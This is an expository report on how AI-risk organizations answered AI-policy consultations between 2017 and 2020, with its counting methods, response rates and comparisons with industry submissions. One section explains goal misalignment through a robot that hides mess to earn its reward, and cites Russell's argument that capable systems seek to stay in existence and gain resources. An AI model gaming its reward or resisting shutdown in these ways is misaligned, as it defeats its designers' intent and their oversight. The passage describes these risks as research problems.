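# How AI-risk organizations responded to public consultations on AI policy, 2017–2020

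## Public consultations on AI and the organizations concerned with catastrophic risk

In a public consultation, officials invite anyone to comment in writing on a policy question or draft before they settle it. Between 2017 and 2020, governments and international bodies held many consultations on artificial intelligence while writing their first AI principles, standards plans and, in the European Union, the groundwork for a law. Companies, trade associations, universities, rights groups and private citizens responded, as did some AI-risk organizations. An AI-risk organization is one whose stated purpose includes reducing catastrophic or existential risk from AI (existential risks threaten humanity's survival) or making advanced AI pursue what people intend. The consulting body usually publishes the comments in a docket, the official file of everything it received, so how often these organizations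 responded is largely on record.

### How a consultation runs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a fairly typical consultation in 2019, after a presidential order that February told it to plan how the federal government should take part in writing AI standards. On 1 May, NIST published a notice in the Federal Register (2019) that listed 18 topics and set a deadline of 31 May for comments. It promised to post every relevant comment unredacted and expected to publish a draft plan for further comment. Respondents could raise anything that would inform the plan, so an organization could put forward a concern that was not among the 18 topics.

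In what Americans call a request for information (RFI), an agency publishes numbered questions before it drafts. By the time an agency seeks comments on a draft, as in the second round that NIST expected, officials have chosen the subjects and most of the words. A respondent then does best to name a clause and offer a replacement, since it is harder to introduce a new subject.

The public sees little of what happens between the comments and the final text. Officials read and sort the responses, sometimes write a summary, and then draft or revise the text. They are not required to answer each comment on an RFI. NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research in computing, took comments from 26 September to 26 October 2018 on an update to the national AI research plan, and the updated plan came out in June 2019. According to NSCAI's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), a review from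 the files of the National Security Commission on AI, the update kept most of the 2016 plan and added an eighth strategy, on public-private partnerships. The commission wrote that NITRD had taken the responses into consideration, but outsiders can learn little from this about which responses led to which changes.

In Britain, many AI consultations were parliamentary calls for evidence. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in its *Call for evidence* (2017), asked eleven questions and gave respondents seven weeks to submit up to six sides of A4. The committee could decide which submissions to accept as evidence and invite some respondents to speak in public. Such a committee makes recommendations in a report to the government, which replies and may decline them. The House of Commons inquiry into robotics and AI opened in March 2016, the committee reported on 12 October,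 and the government responded on 16 January 2017 (UK Parliament, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, 2016).

The European Commission usually consults the public through an online questionnaire. Most questions are multiple choice, with some boxes for free text, and respondents may attach a paper. The Commission used this format in 2020 for its White Paper on AI, the policy paper that preceded the EU's AI law. Officials can easily tabulate the multiple-choice answers, but respondents tend to put their arguments and any wording they propose in the attachment.

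### The organizations

Most AI-risk organizations of the period were university centres or small non-profits, and the best known were in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the risk from advanced AI to a wide readership. FHI closed in 2024, and Sandberg (2024) wrote what he called its epitaph, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. FHI's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studied AI policy, had already left Oxford and become a separate non-profit.

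The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge works on risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilization, according to *Written evidence (RSK0063)* by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues. The philosopher Huw Price co-founded CSER and then became director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a Cambridge centre with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. CFI studies both near-term and long-term questions of AI ethics. CSER calls CFI its sister organisation, and people from each centre helped with the other's evidence to the House of Lords in 2017.

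The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit that has funded AI safety research. It was small during this period. CSER's case study for REF 2021, the British national assessment of university research, describes it as a volunteer-run organization in Boston. The staff note in FLI's *Optimizing AI Safety Research* gives a later figure of more than 20 full-time employees in the US and Europe. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at Berkeley, founded in 2016 by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also in Berkeley, is a non-profit that then did mathematical research on making advanced AI reliable. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank that studies subjects ranging from nuclear war to AI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and set up a for-profit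 arm in 2019. It is now one of the largest commercial developers of AI.

Of these nine, only FHI has closed. They were never fully separate. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a major donor to MIRI and helped found both CSER and FLI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Submissions from different organizations in the same docket are therefore not always independent.

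### Goal alignment and trustworthy AI

An AI system is goal-aligned if it pursues what the relevant people intend rather than a faulty stand-in for it. Suppose a designer wants a clean room and rewards a robot whenever its camera sees no mess. The robot can earn the reward by cleaning the room or by throwing a rug over the mess. A robot that uses the rug has not malfunctioned. It has pursued the reward it was given, which was only a stand-in for a clean room.

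In its 2016 submission to the White House, MIRI used a passage from Stuart Russell to state the problem in general form. When a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining *n* − *k* variables to extreme values, because even a tiny gain in the objective outweighs any loss in something the objective leaves out. If people care about one of the omitted variables, the outcome can be very bad. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

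Officials of the period more often wrote of trustworthy AI, an umbrella term for properties such as safety, robustness, fairness, transparency and accountability. NIST's 2019 notice gave accuracy, transparency, security, privacy and robustness as examples. The robot could have nearly all of these, with an accurate camera, secure software, private recordings and the same behaviour in every room, and still hide the mess. The two ideas overlap, since transparency would help an owner notice the trick and safety, read broadly, covers the whole problem. But a comment that asks for "safe and robust" AI may have nothing to do with goals, and a reader can tell only from its wording. The charity evaluator GiveWell separated the ideas early on, listing "goal-alignment" as its own item alongside robustness and predictability in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*.

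### The responses of 2016

Several of these organizations answered consultations before 2017. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee received 67 written submissions to its robotics and AI inquiry, including a joint one from FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project, a small policy group with close ties to FHI. The committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) lists four more from the same circle: one from the Global Priorities Project alone, and one each from Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI, Simon Beard of CSER, and Price, who wrote in a personal capacity. These five made up about 7 per cent of the submissions.

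The respondents asked mainly for new institutions. The committee cited the joint evidence as proposing a "Warnock-Style" commission, a reference to Baroness Warnock's examination of the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. The Oxford Martin School (2016), which housed FHI, summarized the institute's evidence as advice to take a broad and global view and to create regulatory bodies in industry and government. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Price wanted a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser with an explicit long-term remit, because he expected that short-term concerns would otherwise crowd out long-term ones.

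The committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute. It is hard to credit this to the AI-risk organizations alone, because others had made similar suggestions. The innovation foundation Nesta had argued for a "Machine Intelligence Commission", the campaign group Future Advocacy wanted something modelled on the Warnock inquiry, and Nick Jennings, speaking for a Royal Society working group, called that inquiry a good precedent. The committee also proposed a wider remit than Price had, covering the social, ethical and legal implications of recent and potential developments.

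In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), from 24 May, the Conservative MP Chris Green raised goal alignment by asking Cotton-Barratt how one would design a "value alignment" between a system and human moral codes. Cotton-Barratt replied that researchers were still building agendas for that question. He later told the chair that reasonable people disagreed about whether aligning machines with human interests would be easy or hard, and that nobody should assume it would be easy. In its conclusions, the committee listed verification and validation, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as the issues that needed serious consideration. The list does not name goal alignment, and the closest item is verification, which the committee understood as checking that a system operates as intended.

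The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) allowed less time. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) came out on 27 June and closed on 22 July, with a limit of 2,000 words. Felten and Lyons (2016), two White House technology officials, reported 161 responses when they released them in September. This total counts repeat submissions separately. Among the first 17 entries in OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), one person appears three times and one student's comment appears twice, word for word. Another entry reads, in full, "Use Clarke's three laws!", probably meaning Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics.

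MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints passages from responses that dealt with safety or the long term. MIRI researchers wrote two of these responses, and OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), FLI and Price wrote one each. These six make up just under 4 per cent of the 161 responses, though the true share may be higher because MIRI reprinted only a sample. CHAI could hardly have taken part, because it opened in August. Dockets also exclude private contact with policymakers, who FHI reported had consulted it on a number of occasions around this time.

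Here the organizations did ask for goal alignment, at some length. Bostrom, for FHI, proposed four research topics: supervising a learning system when feedback is scarce, ensuring that it does not resist interruption, preventing it from gaming its reward, and having it infer what users want even when they are not perfectly rational. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that, in the very long term, systems would need to understand their users' values and be aligned with them, and that public funding could help researchers start early. Anthony Aguirre of FLI argued that alignment "is not automatic" and that commercial research would underfund safety work. For MIRI, Nate Soares divided the technical work into specifying the right goals, building systems that reliably pursue them, and making systems that tolerate design errors. His colleague Andrew Critch wanted AI researchers to learn security engineers'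 habit of attacking their own systems to find vulnerabilities.

Nearly all of this is a request for research. MIRI also advised against broad regulation, citing expert uncertainty and the good that AI might do in the near future. It preferred incentives for developers to cooperate, so that they would not race one another and cut corners on safety. In London a few months before, however, FHI had proposed regulatory bodies, and the organizations seem to have had no common position on regulation in 2016.

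Other respondents thought the worry was confused. The US Chamber of Commerce traced fears of rogue AI to the idea that machines could become sentient, and the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and school debating clubs. The concern in Soares's submission, however, was that systems would pursue their programmed goals "all too well", which they could do without becoming sentient. Opinion did not divide neatly by type of organization. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, reported that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, yet it wanted a funded discipline of AI safety engineering and systems whose values matched those of users and society. X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, endorsed a research agenda that included the example of the robot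 hiding its mess.

The National Science and Technology Council issued the White House's report in October 2016, after five public workshops and the RFI. In the passage that MIRI reproduced, the council's technology committee judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified, namely deal with the security, privacy and safety risks already present and invest in research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI had asked for research and advised against broad regulation, so it had little to object to, and it called the result very promising.

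## Deciding which organizations and consultations to count

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often AI-risk organizations answered the consultations of 2017–2020. The closest work, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), analysed 2,664 comments from 40 US dockets on AI. It sorted commenters into individuals, businesses, trade associations, civil society, universities and government, mostly by each organization's main economic activity. That scheme would split up AI-risk organizations, presumably placing FHI and CHAI under universities, FLI and MIRI under civil society, and OpenAI under businesses.

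The other studies have the same gap. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) grouped respondents to three later consultations, in Australia, Colombia and the United States, by how they described themselves. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) used European consultation data to compare businesses with other non-state actors. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026) grouped responses to the European Commission's 2020 consultation by belief. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) used submissions on Australia's AI ethics framework, but to study how people might challenge an algorithm's decision. Anyone counting AI-risk organizations' responses therefore has to start with a list of names.

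### The roster

The core roster has eight entries: FHI (including GovAI), CSER, CFI, FLI, CHAI, MIRI, GCRI and OpenAI. GovAI was part of FHI throughout the period, so separate entries would credit one institute twice for the same letter.

FHI, CSER, FLI and CHAI are easy to include. CSER's founders, for example, set it up in 2012 with the dangers of AI as its main topic, according to the chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). GCRI has a broader focus but qualifies because its stated purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. CFI is a closer call because it also does near-term work, but its long-term work and ties to CSER justify including it.

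MIRI's purpose qualifies it for inclusion, but it did little policy work at the time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), written by MIRI staff, dates the organization's turn towards policy and communications to mid-2023 and describes its earlier work as technical research and building up the field. MIRI is still counted here, and marked absent where it did not respond, because two of its researchers answered a White House consultation in 2016, so it was able to respond. Leaving out organizations because they were quiet would also inflate the response rate.

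OpenAI is the hardest of the eight to classify. Its 2018 charter commits it to research on making advanced AI safe, which meets the definition of an AI-risk organization, but its commercial arm also gave it an interest in how governments regulated its products. It belongs in the core group because of its stated purpose. Any total should still appear with and without it, because one active company could account for much of the result.

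Five more organizations form a wider ring, to be counted separately:

- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University that opened in 2019. Most of its early money came from Open Philanthropy, which also funded CHAI and MIRI. Its stated purpose, however, is to analyse technology and national security, and most of that has little to do with catastrophic risk from AI.
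- The Partnership on AI is a consortium that large technology companies set up in 2016. Safety was one of its themes, and FHI and CFI were members. So were Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a letter from the Partnership cannot be read as the view of its safety-minded members alone.
- The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at Berkeley signed letters to NIST with GovAI and FLI. This shows that it shared some of their aims, but its own field is cybersecurity.
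- The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI governance. Long-term risk falls within its interests, though in these years it worked on much else, and one could as easily call it a civil-society group.
- DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had researchers working on goal alignment. But its parent company may respond on its behalf. Google answered NIST in 2019 and DeepMind did not appear on the list, which leaves open whether DeepMind had a hand in Google's comments. Tran and colleagues avoid the problem by recording DeepMind under Google.

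There is some precedent for treating the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) and the Partnership on AI separately from AI-risk organizations. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) sorted organizations that published on AI policy by type, placing CLTC with think tanks and academia, and the Partnership on AI with civil society, associations and consortiums.

### The consultations

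The table below lists ten consultations. Each opened between 2017 and 2020, invited comments from anyone, and concerned AI policy in general or named AI as a main subject. These conditions exclude consultations on AI in a single field, such as patents, and the OECD's principles, because invited experts drafted them. The list is not a complete record of government consultations on AI in those years.

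It is safer to compile the list of consultations from government notices and fix it before checking who responded. Reading the organizations' own publication pages is the quickest method, but an organization posts the responses it wrote and has no reason to list the consultations it ignored, so the resulting list would inflate the response rate.

Several of the ten consultations asked for comments on a draft, including the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), written by its High-Level Expert Group, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020), which concerned guidance to federal agencies on regulating AI. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out options for a future law. The export-control notice was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which a US agency uses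 to gather views before it proposes a binding rule. It fits the list least well, because AI was only one of the 14 categories of technology it covered and many respondents had no interest in AI.

Several deadlines moved, and the table gives the final ones. The US Commerce Department extended its export-control consultation from 19 December 2018 to 10 January 2019 after requests for more time (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, 2018). NIST moved its deadline from 31 May to 10 June in *Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019). It released its draft plan on 2 July, according to MeriTalk (2019), and NIST's *Draft for Public Review* (2019) gave 19 July as the last day for comments.

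For Australia, the opening date is the date of a news release from CSIRO (2019), the national science agency, whose data unit wrote the discussion paper. The paper, CSIRO's *Artificial Intelligence ethics framework* (2019), gives the closing date. UNESCO's consultation ran from June to August 2020 and included regional meetings and citizen workshops, but only the online part was open to any organization. That part began on 15 July, according to The Business Standard's *Unesco starts global online public consultation on ethics of artificial intelligence*, and ended on 31 July, according to Computer Weekly (2020).

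| Opened | Closed | Issuing body | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2017 | 6 September 2017 | House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | Call for evidence |
| 26 September 2018 | 26 October 2018 | NITRD | RFI on the national AI research plan |
| 19 November 2018 | 10 January 2019 | Bureau of Industry and Security | Advance notice of a rule on export controls |
| 18 December 2018 | 1 February 2019 | European Commission | Draft ethics guidelines |
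| 5 April 2019 | 31 May 2019 | Australian Department of Industry, Innovation and Science | Discussion paper on an ethics framework |
| 1 May 2019 | 10 June 2019 | NIST | RFI on AI standards |
| 2 July 2019 | 19 July 2019 | NIST | Draft plan on AI standards |
| 13 January 2020 | 13 March 2020 | Office of Management and Budget | Draft memorandum to federal agencies |
| 19 February 2020 | 14 June 2020 | European Commission | White Paper with questionnaire |
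| 15 July 2020 | 31 July 2020 | UNESCO | Draft recommendation on ethics |

All eight core organizations existed throughout the ten consultations, so together they had 80 opportunities to respond. CSET had only six, since it opened too late for the first four. Counting every consultation as an opportunity is generous, because a small institute could miss UNESCO's 16-day online window if its staff were busy. The Commission, by contrast, left the White Paper consultation open for almost four months.

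### Two measures

The share of submissions describes a docket:

share of submissions = submissions from AI-risk organizations ÷ all submissions in the docket

The response rate describes the roster:

response rate = times roster organizations responded ÷ times they could have responded

Organizations' response rate and their share of submissions can differ greatly. Suppose four organizations face five consultations, each of which attracts 500 submissions, and they send 15 separate responses out of a possible 20. Their response rate is 75 per cent (15 ÷ 20), but their share of submissions is 0.6 per cent (15 ÷ 2,500). If all four had answered every time, their share would still have been only 0.8 per cent. But in a consultation with 20 submissions, a single letter from one of the four would be a 5 per cent share, even if the other three did not respond.

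A small share of submissions is therefore poor evidence that AI-risk organizations ignored a consultation. It does show that officials received few of their submissions from these organizations, and it can be compared with the shares from industry and civil society. Response rates are harder to compare because nobody has a list of every company that could have responded. The comparison would require a fixed list of companies too, chosen without looking at which ones had responded.

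The share also depends on which comments are included in the total. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and dropped most of them for being under two pages long, because they wanted to study evidence and short comments seldom cite any. Ten letters would be 0.07 per cent of the original comments and 0.4 per cent of the 2,664 they kept. A count of who responded should include short comments, because a one-page letter is still a response. It also doesn't make sense to pool the dockets, because the roughly 1,200 responses to the White Paper would far outnumber the few dozen comments on NIST's draft plan.

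Official totals do not always use the same unit. UNESCO reported more than 800 online responses and more than 50,000 comments on the text from the whole exercise, but only the first figure resembles a count of submissions. For the White Paper, Science|Business (2020) reported 1,215 responses, while AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020) reported over 1,250 replies, including position papers sent without the questionnaire. If the numerator includes a roster organization's stand-alone paper, the denominator has to be the larger total.

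### Rules for doubtful cases

Joint letters are the hardest to count. NIST's *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* has a single entry for GovAI, FLI, CLTC and "certain researchers" at CFI. A joint letter counts as one submission when calculating the share, but as a response from each organization that signed it. An organization that signs a joint letter and also files alone still counts as only one response. In 2018, for example, four scientific societies wrote jointly to NITRD, and three of them also sent their own comments.

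It is unclear whether the same letter should count as a response from CFI, CSER or neither. When the group wrote again about the draft plan, NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) named the CFI researchers as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Haydn Belfield, both of whom also worked at CSER. The main count should credit an organization only when someone writes in its name, which here means GovAI and FLI from the core roster. A second, looser count can add staff who write for themselves, under whichever affiliation they give, so CFI gets a response and CSER does not. The shares for 2016 used the looser count, since they included Huw Price's personal evidence. The distinction should be easy to make in the Lords inquiry, because the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence told respondents to state whether they wrote as individuals or for an organization.

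Entries from the same sender should be merged, because repeat filings inflate the denominator. In NIST's list of responses to the RFI, Ron Rudnicki appears four times, the Software & Information Industry Association three times and Joshua Kroll twice. Merging their entries reduces the list from 97 to 91. James Schoening appears three times, but each time for a different body, so those entries remain separate. Late papers count if the agency put them in the docket, as NIST did with one that arrived a week after the deadline.

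Some responses are available online but missing from the official file. One example is *Response to NITRD, NCO, NSF Request for Information* (2019), a paper from Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory. It was posted in November 2019, more than a year after the consultation closed, and is not among the 46 entries that NITRD published. The public record does not show whether it was submitted in time. A paper missing from a complete docket should not count. NIST's *Request for Information about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019) says that the agency posted every relevant comment it received by the deadline, so absence from its list is fairly good evidence that an organization did not respond.

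Other dockets are incomplete by design. The Lords committee published only evidence it had accepted, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*, and Australia let respondents ask it to withhold their submissions. Aaronson and Moreno found that the government published 447 of 510 submissions to a later Australian consultation. When a docket is incomplete, a copy on an organization's own site can count if it names the consultation and there is evidence that the organization sent it before the deadline. GovAI's *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* is a self-posted copy, but readers can check it against the full feedback that the European Commission offered for download.

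Web pages also disappear. The budget office's notice linked to its draft on the White House website, which each new administration replaces. Researchers can look for missing pages in a web archive, then ask the agency. Tran and colleagues filed freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments that agencies had not made public. If neither method works, researchers should leave the consultation out of the response rate, because a missing docket is not evidence that any organization failed to respond. Suppose one of the ten dockets is lost and the eight core organizations responded 18 times in the other nine. The rate for those nine is 18 ÷ 72, or 25 per cent. The rate across all ten could be anywhere from 22.5 per cent, if none of the eight responded to the lost consultation, to 32.5 per cent, if all of them did.

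## Counting the responses and comparing them with industry and civil society

NIST's two 2019 rounds and the 2017 House of Lords inquiry are the only three of the ten consultations with public lists searchable by name. Across these three, the eight core organizations responded 9 times out of a possible 24 (37.5 per cent). They sent between 1.4 and 3.3 per cent of the submissions to each consultation. Companies and trade associations sent a quarter of the submissions to the Lords and more than half of those to NIST. Civil-society groups, the non-profits that work on rights, consumers, workers or similar public interests, outnumbered AI-risk organizations in the Lords inquiry, matched them in NIST's first round and sent nothing to its second.

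The total number of responses to the EU White Paper is reliable, but many respondents gave no name. The records for the draft EU ethics guidelines and the US budget office's draft memorandum contain too little information to calculate a response rate, though they set some limits on it.

### NIST's request for information, 2019

NIST's list has 91 entries once repeat senders are merged. Three come from the core roster: the joint letter from GovAI, FLI, CLTC and the CFI researchers, and separate comments from CHAI and OpenAI. These make up 3.3 per cent of the entries, or 2.2 per cent without OpenAI.

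The response rate was far higher. Four of the eight organizations on the core roster responded: FHI (counting GovAI's signature), FLI, CHAI and OpenAI. The looser count also includes CFI, whose researchers took part in the joint letter, for a total of five. CSER, MIRI and GCRI are in neither count. Writing jointly slightly lowered the core roster's share of responses. If GovAI and FLI had sent separate letters, the roster would have had 4 of 92 entries, or 4.3 per cent.

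In the wider group, CSET and the Partnership on AI sent their own comments, and CLTC signed the joint letter. Adding those two comments brings the combined share to 5.5 per cent (5 of 91).

Civil-society groups were just as scarce, and only three appear: the World Institute on Disability, the Center for Democracy & Technology, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The 34 companies and 15 trade associations that responded sent 49 of the 91 entries, or 54 per cent, about 16 for every entry from the core roster.

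Some of the sorting is debatable. The 34 companies include Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit health provider, and UL, which tests and certifies products. The 15 trade associations include the AI Security Alliance, whose type is unclear from its name. Excluding these three would reduce industry's entries from 49 to 46. The telecommunications body ATIS, the Object Management Group and ACT-IAC, which brings together officials and contractors, all have close ties to companies, and counting them as industry would raise the figure from 49 to 52. Industry's share is therefore between 51 and 57 per cent, and no other group comes close under any plausible sorting.

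Industry respondents included the AI developers Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Bank of America, the health insurer Anthem, an insurance agency, and associations of carmakers and mortgage lenders also responded, and many of these were more likely to buy AI systems than to develop them.

The other 34 entries came from a mixed group:

- 12 from standards bodies and professional societies, such as ASTM International and the American Bar Association's science and technology section
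- 8 from research institutes and academics
- 8 from individuals or small groups who named no institution
- 2 from federal offices
- 4 from senders that fit none of these groups, including the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank

NIST extended its original deadline of 31 May, and all three core entries arrived after that date, between 6 and 10 June. Without the extension, there would have been no core entries unless the organizations had submitted earlier. Of the 91 senders, 62 first appear in June, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. CSET, the Partnership on AI and EPIC met the original deadline.

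### NIST's draft plan, 2019

NIST gave people 17 days in July to comment on the draft plan, and the number of responses fell by about half, to 43, each from a different sender. One response (2.3 per cent) came from the core roster. It was a second joint comment from GovAI, FLI, CLTC and the two CFI researchers, so two of the eight core organizations responded, or three on the looser count. CHAI and OpenAI did not respond again, but CSET did, and including it raises the share to 4.7 per cent.

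No rights, consumer or disability group commented on the draft. Industry sent 24 entries, from 18 companies and six trade associations. That was 56 per cent of the total, almost the same share as in the first round. Federal offices sent seven, up from two. They included the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and several parts of the Department of Homeland Security, all commenting on another agency's plan.

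Most respondents to the request for information did not comment on the draft. Of the 49 companies and trade associations that responded, 18 (37 per cent) commented on the draft, compared with two of the four core AI-risk organizations and none of the three civil-society groups. The AI-risk figure depends on one coalition's decision to comment again, so it is weak evidence that these organizations were more persistent than industry.

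The share of submissions also gives a long comment the same weight as a short one. The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019) proposed ten separate changes, marked five of them as major, and supplied the specific replacement text that NIST's form required. It counts as one entry in 43. A fuller comparison would count proposed changes instead of letters, but that would require reading and coding every industry comment in the same way.

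### The House of Lords inquiry, 2017

*AI in the UK* (2018), the final report of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, gives a total of 223 pieces of written evidence and lists the witnesses alphabetically. A submission with several authors takes up several lines in the list. Seven academics, for example, share the reference number AIC0029. The list contains 223 distinct reference numbers, which matches the committee's total. Counting repeat senders only once reduces the count to 215.

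FHI submitted one piece of evidence and CFI submitted five, two of them jointly with CSER. No other sender submitted more than two. The merging rule reduces these six items to three submissions: one from FHI, one from CFI alone, and one from CFI with CSER. This makes the core share 1.4 per cent (3 ÷ 215). Without merging it would be 2.7 per cent (6 ÷ 223), and the difference comes almost entirely from CFI's repeated submissions. A reader who thinks each additional paper gave the committee something new might reasonably prefer the higher figure.

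A seventh item, AIC0150, is harder to assign. The committee listed its five authors as individuals, but the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) describes it as evidence that Simon Beard submitted with input from Martina Kunz of CFI, Andrew Ware of the University of New Hampshire, and three CSER colleagues. It belongs in the looser count, where it raises the share to 1.9 per cent, or 3.1 per cent without merging. It does not change the response rate, because CSER also signed evidence in its own name.

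Three of the eight core organizations responded, all of them British. The five American ones, FLI, CHAI, MIRI, GCRI and OpenAI, did not respond. The inquiry was open to Americans, and some took part, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the research institute Data & Society, and two Washington trade associations. From the wider ring, DeepMind and the AI Initiative, a project of The Future Society, each submitted evidence under their own names. Including these two brings the share to 2.3 per cent (5 of 215).

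Industry was much less dominant in the British inquiry than at NIST. It sent 53 submissions, a quarter of the total: 47 from companies, including law firms and consultancies, and six from trade associations such as techUK and the CBI. Civil-society groups sent 11, or 5.1 per cent, including Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Big Brother Watch and Guide Dogs. A broader definition of civil society that included medical charities, the Charities Aid Foundation, Data & Society and an academic human-rights project would bring the count to about 16. On either count, the inquiry drew several times as many civil-society groups as NIST did, with little more than twice as many submissions overall. Most of the remaining 146 submissions came from academics, professional bodies, public agencies and private individuals. The governments of Canada, China, Japan and South Korea also sent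 submissions.

The absences are not quite certain, because the list covers only accepted evidence. The committee's reference numbers run up to AIC0248, and 25 of them are missing from the list. These may belong to submissions that the committee rejected or the senders withdrew, or they may never have been used. All five American organizations could have sent submissions that were rejected or withdrawn, though nothing suggests that any of them did.

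Besides taking written evidence, the committee met some of these organizations in person. It heard 57 witnesses, including Nick Bostrom of FHI in the first session, but none from the other core organizations. It visited DeepMind in September 2017 and met CFI academics in Cambridge that November. These meetings do not count as responses, because the committee chose whom to see.

### The EU White Paper, 2020

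The White Paper consultation received 1,215 contributions, by far the most of any consultation with a reliable total. The European Commission attributed 406 to citizens, 352 to business, 160 to civil society (including 129 from non-governmental organizations), 152 to academic institutions, 73 to public authorities and 72 to others.

Core organizations and their staff are known to have sent three submissions. GovAI wrote one as part of FHI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent detailed recommendations in *Additional Comments on the “White Paper”* (2020). Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues at Cambridge submitted the third, *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (2020), under their own names, but CSER published it as the work of "our researchers". The main count therefore credits FHI and FLI, and the looser count adds CSER.

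AI-risk organizations made two of the 1,215 submissions, or 0.16 per cent. Excluding citizens, who wrote for themselves, leaves 809 organizations and raises the share to 0.25 per cent, or 0.37 per cent with the Cambridge paper. Businesses made 29 per cent of all submissions and 44 per cent of those from organizations. Civil society, including consumer groups and trade unions, made 13 per cent and 20 per cent respectively.

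More of the core organizations may have responded, but even one submission from each of the eight would have made up only 0.7 per cent of the total, or 1 per cent excluding citizens. Using the higher total of about 1,250 barely changes these shares. The response rate of two in eight is much less certain. It is a minimum, because an organization could have filled in the questionnaire without posting a copy.

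Even a search by name of the feedback that the Commission published might miss a core organization that responded. Tallberg and colleagues counted 1,216 contributions in their data and found that 460 had no information about the sender. They identified only 132 respondents as private citizens, while the Commission counted 406. The missing citizens can therefore account for at most 274 of the 460 nameless contributions, so at least 186 came from organizations of some kind.

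Their study also shows how easily research on this consultation can miss AI-risk organizations. Tallberg and colleagues set aside 119 responses from entities outside the EU before building their main sample of 505. The eight core organizations were all based in the United States or in Britain, which had left the EU three weeks before the consultation opened. The main sample would therefore include none of them unless one gave an address inside the EU. It might be fairer to compare these organizations with other respondents from outside the EU. The submissions from FHI and FLI would be about 1.7 per cent of the 119, close to the share in the Lords inquiry.

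Businesses made up 40 per cent of the 505 respondents, non-governmental and consumer organizations 22 per cent, and academic institutions 17 per cent. Only about a quarter of the business respondents worked in technology, which fits the mix of banks, insurers and manufacturers in NIST's list. Tallberg and colleagues saw no serious imbalance between types of respondent, but they could not test this properly because nobody knows how many organizations had a stake in AI policy. They cited earlier studies in which business took a larger part in EU consultations on obscure and technical subjects, though AI, while technical, was no longer obscure by 2020.

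The Future of Life Institute expected to be outnumbered, and told the Commission in its comments that many companies and their associations would probably ask for a weaker approach. It urged the Commission not to give way, and pointed to an open letter in which AI researchers and policy experts supported foresight in regulation. The signatures may have helped its case, but signing a letter is different from responding to a consultation, so the signatories do not count as respondents.

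### The draft ethics guidelines and the OMB memorandum

The draft ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI drew more than 500 comments by 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission. The total is not broken down by type of sender, and none of the eight core organizations is confirmed to have responded. Their response rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent, but if each had commented once, they would have accounted for no more than 1.6 per cent of the comments.

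The record is worse for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) draft memorandum on regulating AI, because there is no reliable total number of responses from which to calculate each group's share. Finding the responses also requires searching more than one docket number. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *200313 Comments AI Regulatory Guidance OMB* (2020) cites a number ending in 2020-00261, while the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, used one beginning with OMB_FRDOC.

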